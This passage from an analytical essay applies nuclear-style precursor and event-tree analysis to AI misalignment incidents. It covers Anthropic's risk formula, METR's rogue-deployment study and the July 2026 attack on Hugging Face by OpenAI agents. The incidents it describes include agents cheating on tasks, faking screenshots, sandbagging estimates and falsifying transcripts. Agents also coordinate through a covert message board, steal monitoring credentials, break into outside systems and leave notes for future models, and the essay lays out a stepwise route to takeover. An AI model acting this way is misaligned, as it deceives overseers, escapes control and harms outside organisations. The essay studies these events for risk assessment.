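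| Other safeguards stop the agents from doing serious damage | A global catastrophe becomes much more likely | An example of how large the increase might be |
| People outside the company contain the damage | Catastrophe | Nothing, because the pathway has already ended |

An analyst would also have to add gates linking the tree to other pathways. Agents that had escaped supervision could poison the next model's training data or copy their weights to an outside server, and Anthropic lists each of these as a separate pathway.

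Suppose staff discover that three unauthorised agents have been running for a week. The first barrier failed, and the monitors failed for most of that week, so a precursor analyst would assign each failure a probability of 1. The staff then shut the agents down, but the analyst would still need the probability that staff would have failed to do so. Anthropic's judgement that mitigation is likely does not provide a figure. For the last two barriers, the analyst would need to work out what the agents could have done with more time.

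A barrier can also be missing without any agent trying to exploit the gap. Mowshowitz's list of disclosures in the August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A reactor analyst would treat the missing monitoring like a generator that was out of service, and calculate how much the risk rose during that time.

### The August formula

In August, Anthropic added a formula that covers all eight pathways. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if the computation could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The definition covers a hidden plan even if the resulting answer looks harmless.

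The formula starts by dividing the total expected harm, after mitigation, into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk through pathways not on the list + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

Anthropic's list covers the risk from unintentional misalignment that acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic rates the risk from other pathways low because it argues that its list is sufficient. It also rates the risk from deliberate misalignment low, arguing that few people would have both the motive and the ability to build misalignment into a model without being caught.

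Anthropic then divides covered risk by the type of misalignment. Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is:

P × H × U.

Here P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent. Covered risk is the sum of the three products. The August report argues for the following ratings in a series of numbered claims:

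| Type of misalignment | P: it occurs | H: expected harm | U: unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with H (Claim 4) | Low when combined with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

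Together, these ratings imply that covered risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it was less certain than before. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the increase.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but its terms are hard to measure. The verbal ratings can hide large disagreements. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 10, the product of two low terms is 1 in 10,000 for the first reader and 1 in 100 for the second.

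A precursor analyst could still use one feature of the formula. When somebody observes a new kind of misbehaviour, it moves from "unknown" to "known", and P rises to 1 or close to it. A reactor analyst similarly sets the probability of an initiating event to 1 once it has happened. The remaining product, H × U, is the expected harm given that the misalignment exists. To turn this into a conditional accident probability, the analyst would have to break H into the steps between the misbehaviour and the harm.

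### If a model could hide

Claim 1 in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate them and limit what they do. Most of the ratings in the formula depend on this claim, though it does not rate any single term itself.

Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, largely because nobody has seen it, but that is good evidence only if a misaligned model would show signs. Anthropic also expects to limit the harm by catching models as they misbehave, which works only if they cannot hide it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Strong covert capabilities would therefore be a common-cause failure, raising both P and U.

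To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if models are bad at hiding, the chance of undiscovered pervasive misalignment (P) is 1 in 1,000 and the share of the harm that safeguards would miss (U) is a tenth. If models are good at hiding, suppose P is 1 in 10 and U is nine-tenths. P × U is then 1 in 10,000 for models that hide badly and 900 in 10,000 for models that hide well. Even if there is only a 1 in 20 chance that models hide well, the average is about 46 in 10,000, so an analyst who assumed that Claim 1 was true would underestimate the risk by a factor of 46.

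Anthropic tests covert capabilities directly. In SHADE-Arena, a test described in the pilot, a model has to complete a harmless task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The August case likewise reports that the models tested were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions.

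A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose. Anthropic argued in the pilot that this was very unlikely for Opus 4, because the model would have had to recognise the test and decide to reason openly without any of this appearing in its written reasoning. It would also have had to hide its motives almost everywhere else. But the company expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its assessments, and the August report lists undetected covert capabilities and awareness of being tested among its main limitations.

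Training can also weaken this evidence. Anthropic disclosed in the pilot that its training of Opus 4 had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz finds a similar disclosure in August that grading had put pressure on models' reasoning during training. A model trained this way may leave things out of its reasoning without planning to deceive, which makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

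### Four break-ins and a lower level of confidence

There were soon real events to apply the formula to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

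The case that most worried Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran the scenario with the transcript altered to make this evidence clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

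An experiment like this could supply a branch probability. The model's tendency to stop when there are signs of real harm is a barrier, and enough reruns would show how often that barrier fails. Anthropic could repeat the test with stronger and weaker signs, much as reactor analysts use different failure rates for different conditions.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier models, so the incidents count as known misalignment in the formula. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete their tasks, with no larger aim. It also found no attempt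 at concealment in the four cases, which is consistent with Claim 1.

How the incidents were found is less reassuring. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic searched only after the events at OpenAI, and asks whether the company would notice if its models misbehaved. The search also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found that one in August, about seven months later.

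The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, at least among incidents that leave clear traces, but weaker evidence that monitoring would stop one in time. However, the tests ran in an outside partner's environment, so the delay may not reflect how well Anthropic monitors its everyday internal work.

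Misbehaviour was more common in some settings, as a separate incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August report.

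The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic had supported Claim 3 partly with experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting misbehaviour was easy to spot, and Anthropic thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything so severe. The attack made it less confident of this. Anthropic changed a rating in response to an incident at another company, as it should in a precursor programme, but it did so by judgement because it had no figure to update.

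### Why METR agreed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), it agreed with the pilot's conclusion after seeing an unredacted draft. In March 2026, METR reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent it a revised version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments across four companies.

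The most important review for the August formula is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk low as of July, but they thought this was due more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report nowhere near adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

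In the formula's terms, METR accepted the low total but was less confident in the low ratings for P and U. The low total then depends mostly on H, which is low because current models could not do enough damage even if they tried. That reason becomes weaker with each more capable model. Similarly, a nuclear regulator would be uneasy about a plant that was safe mainly because its reactor was small if the owner planned to enlarge it every few months.

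Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it studied how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Limited capabilities may therefore be a quickly weakening barrier to catastrophe.

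### Using the list to assess an incident

The pathways give an analyst a better end state than ASI-PATH does, as long as the analyst stops at the completed pathway and people can confirm it was completed.

Anthropic names some of the further failures that a pathway would need. For reversible harms from internal use, other than sandbagging, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then limit the damage. An analyst could add the failure of any of these steps to a tree. Mowshowitz doubts this argument because a dangerous attempt might look like the ordinary misbehaviour that the company already tolerates. The steps also cover only events inside the company, so they do not show how a catastrophe would follow.

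None of the pathways clearly fits the four break-ins. No model copied its weights or set up a rogue deployment. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, where others might install it, but it did this to complete a task, not to help a future misaligned model. An analyst can file the incidents under known misalignment in the formula, but that category would include almost any observed misbehaviour and does not show what else would have had to happen for a catastrophe to follow.

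Anthropic could reply that the list covers only routes to catastrophe and that these incidents were not on one, but it would then need to explain why no plausible further failures could have made them catastrophic, since a precursor always falls short of the accident. Sattison's view that an event which fits nowhere in a model may expose a gap in it also counts against Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects to that claim because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained why it had each one covered, which shows little about how it would cope with a ninth.

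The grounds for the branch probabilities are the weakest part. Anthropic wrote in the pilot that it did not understand its pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate of risk, and the August report still gives its ratings in words, not numbers. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The August report partly meets this standard, because its claims are numbered and a critic who rejects one can see which others fail as a result. But a critic still cannot change one number and recalculate the result, as INPO did for the Browns Ferry fire.

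## METR's test for rogue deployments and its 44 incidents

One of Anthropic's eight pathways ends with agents running inside the company without people's knowledge or permission. METR assessed the risk of this outcome, called a rogue deployment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers the agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, and both later investigated the July attack on Hugging Face with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

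### What the companies agreed to

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on what could be made public. The companies had no right to approve the public report.

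METR acknowledges limits in its process. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redacted material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

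Letting companies leave silently seriously weakens the results as an incident record, because a company with alarming evidence would have the most reason to leave. American nuclear plants do not have this option. Later arrangements gave METR more freedom. In its November review of Anthropic's report, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that employees have.

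### An end state with degrees

A rogue deployment that any employee could notice and stop is less dangerous than one that survives a determined search. METR therefore graded deployments by robustness, meaning how hard people could try to find or stop them without succeeding. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, describes the smallest kind, in which an agent takes roughly as much computing power as its human user could access, runs other agents on it, and hides this from casual oversight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what agents could do beyond that.

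| What the deployment would have to withstand | Could agents in early 2026 have managed it? |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the agent's user | Plausibly |
| An active investigation by the company, if the deployment was large | No |
| A high-priority effort by the company to shut it down | No |

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so these answers apply only to the agents it assessed. It tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026.

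### The evidence

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A METR researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that guessed would get about 16 right, give or take three, and one that was right 60 per cent of the time would get about 19. The result is therefore good evidence that the models lack real expertise, but the test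 can't reliably distinguish slight skill from guessing.

On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. The article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. AI companies report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tasks. An analyst could not use a single figure for motive, because the probability of misbehaviour depends heavily on the task.

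An agent might also cheat by taking extra computing power. In a case that 80,000 Hours considers especially relevant, Opus 4.6 was instructed to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account provided had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only its answers, then found a free model online and used that instead. An agent cheating to finish a task might start a small rogue deployment but would have little reason to keep it running afterwards. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

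On opportunity, METR found that company monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that people or agents could disable or fool them. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model and got past the monitors with modest effort. This does not show that Anthropic's defences were worse than other companies', because Anthropic was the first to invite such a test. Rein thought the monitors could easily miss any one rogue action, but that a model would need to take many actions to achieve much. He expected staff to catch such a model within days or at most weeks.

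METR thought current models would have a much harder time beating the monitors than Rein did, because he could plan in private, while the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks and monitors could read it. If the monitors had read Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. This argument holds only as long as models need to write out their plans and do so honestly. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but training can distort it unintentionally.

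### Three conditions that must hold together

Means, motive and opportunity resemble three branches of a fault tree joined by AND, because a rogue deployment needs all three and people can prevent it by removing any one. They have no set order, unlike the barriers in a reactor's event tree, where after a loss of grid power the diesel generators have to fail before the portable generators matter.

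The UK's National Protective Security Authority treats the risk from human insiders in a similar way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that, under the authority's guidance, malicious behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The paper compares this guidance with an example AI safety case that considered capability and opportunity but included little about motivation.

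The conditions must also hold for the same agents at the same time. METR's evidence came from separate sources: tests of what models could do, incidents in which they cheated, and Rein's attempts to get past monitors. Rein's success shows that a person with his skills had an opportunity, but it is weaker evidence that a model had one if it could not distinguish good strategies from bad ones.

The number of agents that meet all three conditions depends heavily on how often the conditions coincide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds for 1 agent in 100. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for 1 agent in a million, so the company would usually have no such agent. But a company might give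 its hardest tasks to its most capable agents and allow them broad permissions. If the same 1 agent in 100 met all three conditions, the company would have 300 such agents at any one time.

An event tree is more useful once a rogue deployment has started. According to 80,000 Hours, agents that wanted to keep it running for weeks would have to retain access to computers, create backups, communicate without leaving suspicious traces, and avoid notice in system and billing records. If staff became suspicious, the records would also have to withstand an investigation. An analyst could make each requirement a branch, though a single mistake might cause the agents to fail several requirements.

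### Two scales for 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* plots 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Its two scales are overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Twenty-five of the cases involve both.

Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task's bounds. Higher up, the agent subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. It judged overreach by how hard it would be for a person to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents came from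 Anthropic's published assessment of Opus 4.7, so a different grader should check at least those placements.

The table applies METR's definitions to three of the incidents. The positions are approximate and are not METR's scores.

| Incident | Overreach | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a fake screenshot of a web app to show that it had finished its task | Low: it claimed to have done work it had not done, but did not need forbidden access | Moderate: it lied, but its user could find out by trying to open the app |
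| An agent saw the correct answer by accident, then made its own estimate less precise to avoid suspicion | Low: it did not break in to get the answer | Higher: the estimate alone would look honest |
| An agent tricked the program checking its answer to a puzzle, using code designed to delete itself afterwards | Higher: it bypassed the check | Higher: it tried to remove the evidence |

Anthropic had further evidence of deception in the third case. Researchers found that as the model ran the commands that removed the code, its internal activity showed patterns associated with strategic manipulation.

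The chart helps rank two incidents when one is worse on both scales, so the third incident clearly ranks above the first. But an agent that openly breaks out of a sandbox might score high on overreach and low on deception, while one that fakes its results might score the opposite way. Ranking those two would require judging how much each scale matters.

The chart could also show a trend if newer models reached higher tiers, but the trend would be hard to interpret because of how METR collected the incidents. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only reflect that it publishes more, and an apparent increase in severity could come from better detection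 or from changes in how METR chose incidents.

Repeating the same test is a better way to measure a trend than counting published incidents. OpenAI gave successive models an impossible programming task, and 80,000 Hours reports that the share of attempts in which they lied about completing it went from 10 per cent to 7 per cent and then 29 per cent. The test covers only one kind of deception, but a change in which incidents were published cannot explain the increase.

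### The same score with different failures left

None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their transcripts or other logs. METR therefore thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it. Because of that condition, an analyst would need to know whether monitoring was running in each case, how likely it was to miss the behaviour, and whether staff would have responded in time.

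METR's chart can show which incidents were nearly as severe as a minimal rogue deployment would have required, but it does not identify the missing steps. Suppose two agents escape similar sandboxes and tell the same lie about it. One reaches an empty test computer. The other reaches an account that could start hundreds of computers, but its task ends before it uses the account. Both could get the same scores because the chart measures what the agents did, even though the second was much closer to starting a rogue deployment.

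The chart also excludes weaknesses that no agent has tried to exploit. If monitoring failed for a month without an incident, the chart would show no point, though a precursor programme would count the lapse. METR counts such weaknesses as evidence of opportunity, but an analyst would also need to know how long each had existed. Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day of Rein finding it, but the speed of the fix does not show how long agents could have exploited it before then.

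### Applying the tests to METR's method

METR's end state, a rogue deployment, is clearer than an artificial superintelligence gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Once somebody finds a group of agents, investigators can usually tell whether anyone knew about or authorised them. Some cases would still be borderline, such as an agent with an employee's full permissions that starts other agents without asking. Robustness is harder to establish, because a deployment that staff stop easily might have survived a weaker response. The end state falls well short of a catastrophe, and METR does not claim that current agents could take over.

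METR names some of the further failures. It gives three conditions that agents need to start a rogue deployment and describes the difficulties of hiding one, which they would have to overcome to keep it running. But METR does not connect these failures into a tree or work out which of them still had to happen after each incident.

METR's rules for placing an event are the strongest part of the method, because the definitions and tiers let an outsider score a new incident. The two scores are less useful for locating that incident on a route to a rogue deployment. Incidents that involve no deliberate misbehaviour cannot be placed on the chart.

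The evidence for estimating branch probabilities is incomplete. METR has measured how often agents cheat on particular tasks, and Rein's exercise suggests ways to test monitors. But the word "plausibly" does not specify a probability, and the separate results do not show how often means, motive and opportunity occur together. Cotra wrote in September that researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure whether stronger AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over.

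The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR has since proposed letting outside researchers run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations, partly to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. For the agent that borrowed a free model, researchers could vary the resources within its reach and record how often it took them, which would supply one of the missing branch probabilities.

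## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and what else would have had to fail

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents took effective steps to falsify the record of their actions during a test in which about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. None of the agents on METR's chart did this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as that investigation.

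The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

### How the attack unfolded

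On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, and many of those given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

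OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal service, Artifactory. On 8 July one agent realised that others could read the names of folders it created there, and used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used Artifactory as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

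Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected, and some hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think learning this was a stronger motive for the attack than stealing answers.

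OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for answers. But the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees that guesses about the scorer kept many agents attacking after they had the correct flag.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it found a flaw that exposed files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 already established on the message board. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code.

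At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Nobody has established why. The remaining agents broke into more systems until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect. When agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people.

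OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the false commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different records.

### Warnings beforehand and a second intrusion

The July attack followed two months of similar behaviour. The table gives the main events from OpenAI's timeline.

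| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | No reported response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team noticed message board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | No response that day |
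| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashed Artifactory | Staff found the intrusion, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service |
| 7 to 8 July | Agents regained internet access and created a new message board | Staff had restarted the tests and did not notice |

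Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A precursor programme would have analysed at least the May and June events separately. The rebuild fixed one weakness, but Artifactory still connected the agents to each other and, indirectly, to the internet, so an analyst on 7 July would have had little reason to expect the isolation to hold.

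Other agents had already affected outsiders. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for Artifactory. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

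That tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, which led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack the next day. But staff only began stopping the tests at 17:37, and much of the intrusion happened in between. This second intrusion fell outside the investigators' scope, and 80,000 Hours notes that no independent account of it exists.

### The barriers as an event tree

An event tree for the incident could start when agents stuck on a task look for unauthorised ways to complete it. The table lists the barriers after that point.

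| Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay within their task | Most agents on the message board joined the attack, though some refused | Failed |
| Isolation from other agents | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Failed |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out through Artifactory | Failed |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests | Out of service |
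| Security alerts and staff response | Staff let a test continue in June but stopped the tests on 19 July | Failed, then held |
| Hugging Face's defences | Agents broke in, and the company shut them out on 13 July | Failed, then held |
| Control over changes to Hugging Face's software | Agents drafted a change to private code, but it never took effect | Held |
| Protection of model weights | Neither report describes agents copying their weights | Not known to have been tested |
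| Shutdown of agents that resist | Neither report describes agents resisting a shutdown | Never tested |
| Emergency action by governments | The incident ended without it | Never tested |

OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. That may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June. Under new rules for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

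The barriers also shared a cause of failure, because agents used Artifactory to contact each other, reach the internet and later break into OpenAI's research computers.

Some of the protection was luck, because nobody designed the sudden stop on 12 July as a safeguard. An analyst should not count on it happening again. A fair assessment would include what the coordinators and their agents could have done in the day or more before Hugging Face shut them out.

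OpenAI describes another close call, in which agents replaced a trusted program in Artifactory's store with their own version. If OpenAI's test system had started or restarted a machine that used the program, the agents' version could have run automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. An analyst could estimate the probability of it happening from how often such machines restart and how long the false version was available, much as the NRC does for equipment out of service.

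The tree could also have several end states. If the change to Hugging Face's code had taken effect, the company's users might have been at risk. 80,000 Hours points out that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have done much more damage. The further failures needed for those outcomes would differ from the ones needed for an AI takeover.

### Cotra's route from the incident to takeover

Two days after the investigation came out, Cotra gave her personal view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her argument, much of which appears in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, describes a takeover that begins inside the AI company:

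1. Agents establish a lasting covert deployment there.
2. They draw in later, more capable models and try to align them with the group's interests.
3. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
4. As the company hands over more of its work, they come to control its operations and the development of new AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, which allows the agents to seize hard power, the ability to compel people by force.

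| Step | Evidence from the incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting covert deployment | Agents gained the access they might need, but nobody has reported a deployment that lasted | Supported by evidence |
| Recruitment of later models | A different model used what earlier agents had left behind | Observed for tools, conjectured for shared goals |
| Compromised monitoring | Agents falsified some transcripts and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool | Supported by evidence |
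| Control of the company | None | Conjectured |
| Hard power | None | Conjectured |

The July agents do not clearly count as a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running. But they did establish a foothold. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as arguing that the public evidence did not rule out a persistent deployment after 12 July, or even agents copying their own weights. He doubted that either had happened because the consequences would be obvious by now. That is only partly reassuring, since agents running covertly would try to avoid obvious consequences.

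Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) states that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. Cotra's route would not require such copying, because it can take place entirely on the company's own computers.

The second step has the most direct support, which includes the intrusion on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its method for proving who had written a message. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes about escaping OpenAI's constraints, apparently for future versions of itself.

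None of this shows that agents tried to shape the goals of later models, but habits can spread without such an attempt. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, and that training rewarded some cheating.

The evidence on monitoring is mixed. According to one source in the same Reuters report, monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. But the security tool whose credentials the agents obtained on 19 July also exposed the agents. The falsified transcripts were aimed at a scorer, but the same technique could mislead a person who read them.

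### Why halfway does not mean a 50 per cent chance

Cotra was describing how far the July attack had gone. She compared it with publicly known cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents typically edited a test or opened a forbidden answer file. The attack was much further along in scale, cooperation and ambition, but the comparison doesn't show how likely the remaining steps were.

Suppose three steps remain, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the probability of takeover is:

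0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000.

If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or about 1 in 2.

The incident has progressed equally far in both cases, but takeover is about 500 times more likely in the second. Similarly, the storm at Duane Arnold destroyed every connection to outside power, but the chance of core damage was only 8 in 10,000 because the remaining barriers were good.

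The distance also depends on how an analyst divides the route into steps. If control of the company were split into control of its code, computing power, training runs and staff decisions, the incident would have completed a smaller share of the steps, although the danger would be the same.

Cotra also wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. After questions from readers, she expanded her explanation, which made it clearer that she was not predicting a takeover in that time. Her forecast covers only whether agents could take this first step toward a takeover, not whether they would try.

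### Replies to the alarm

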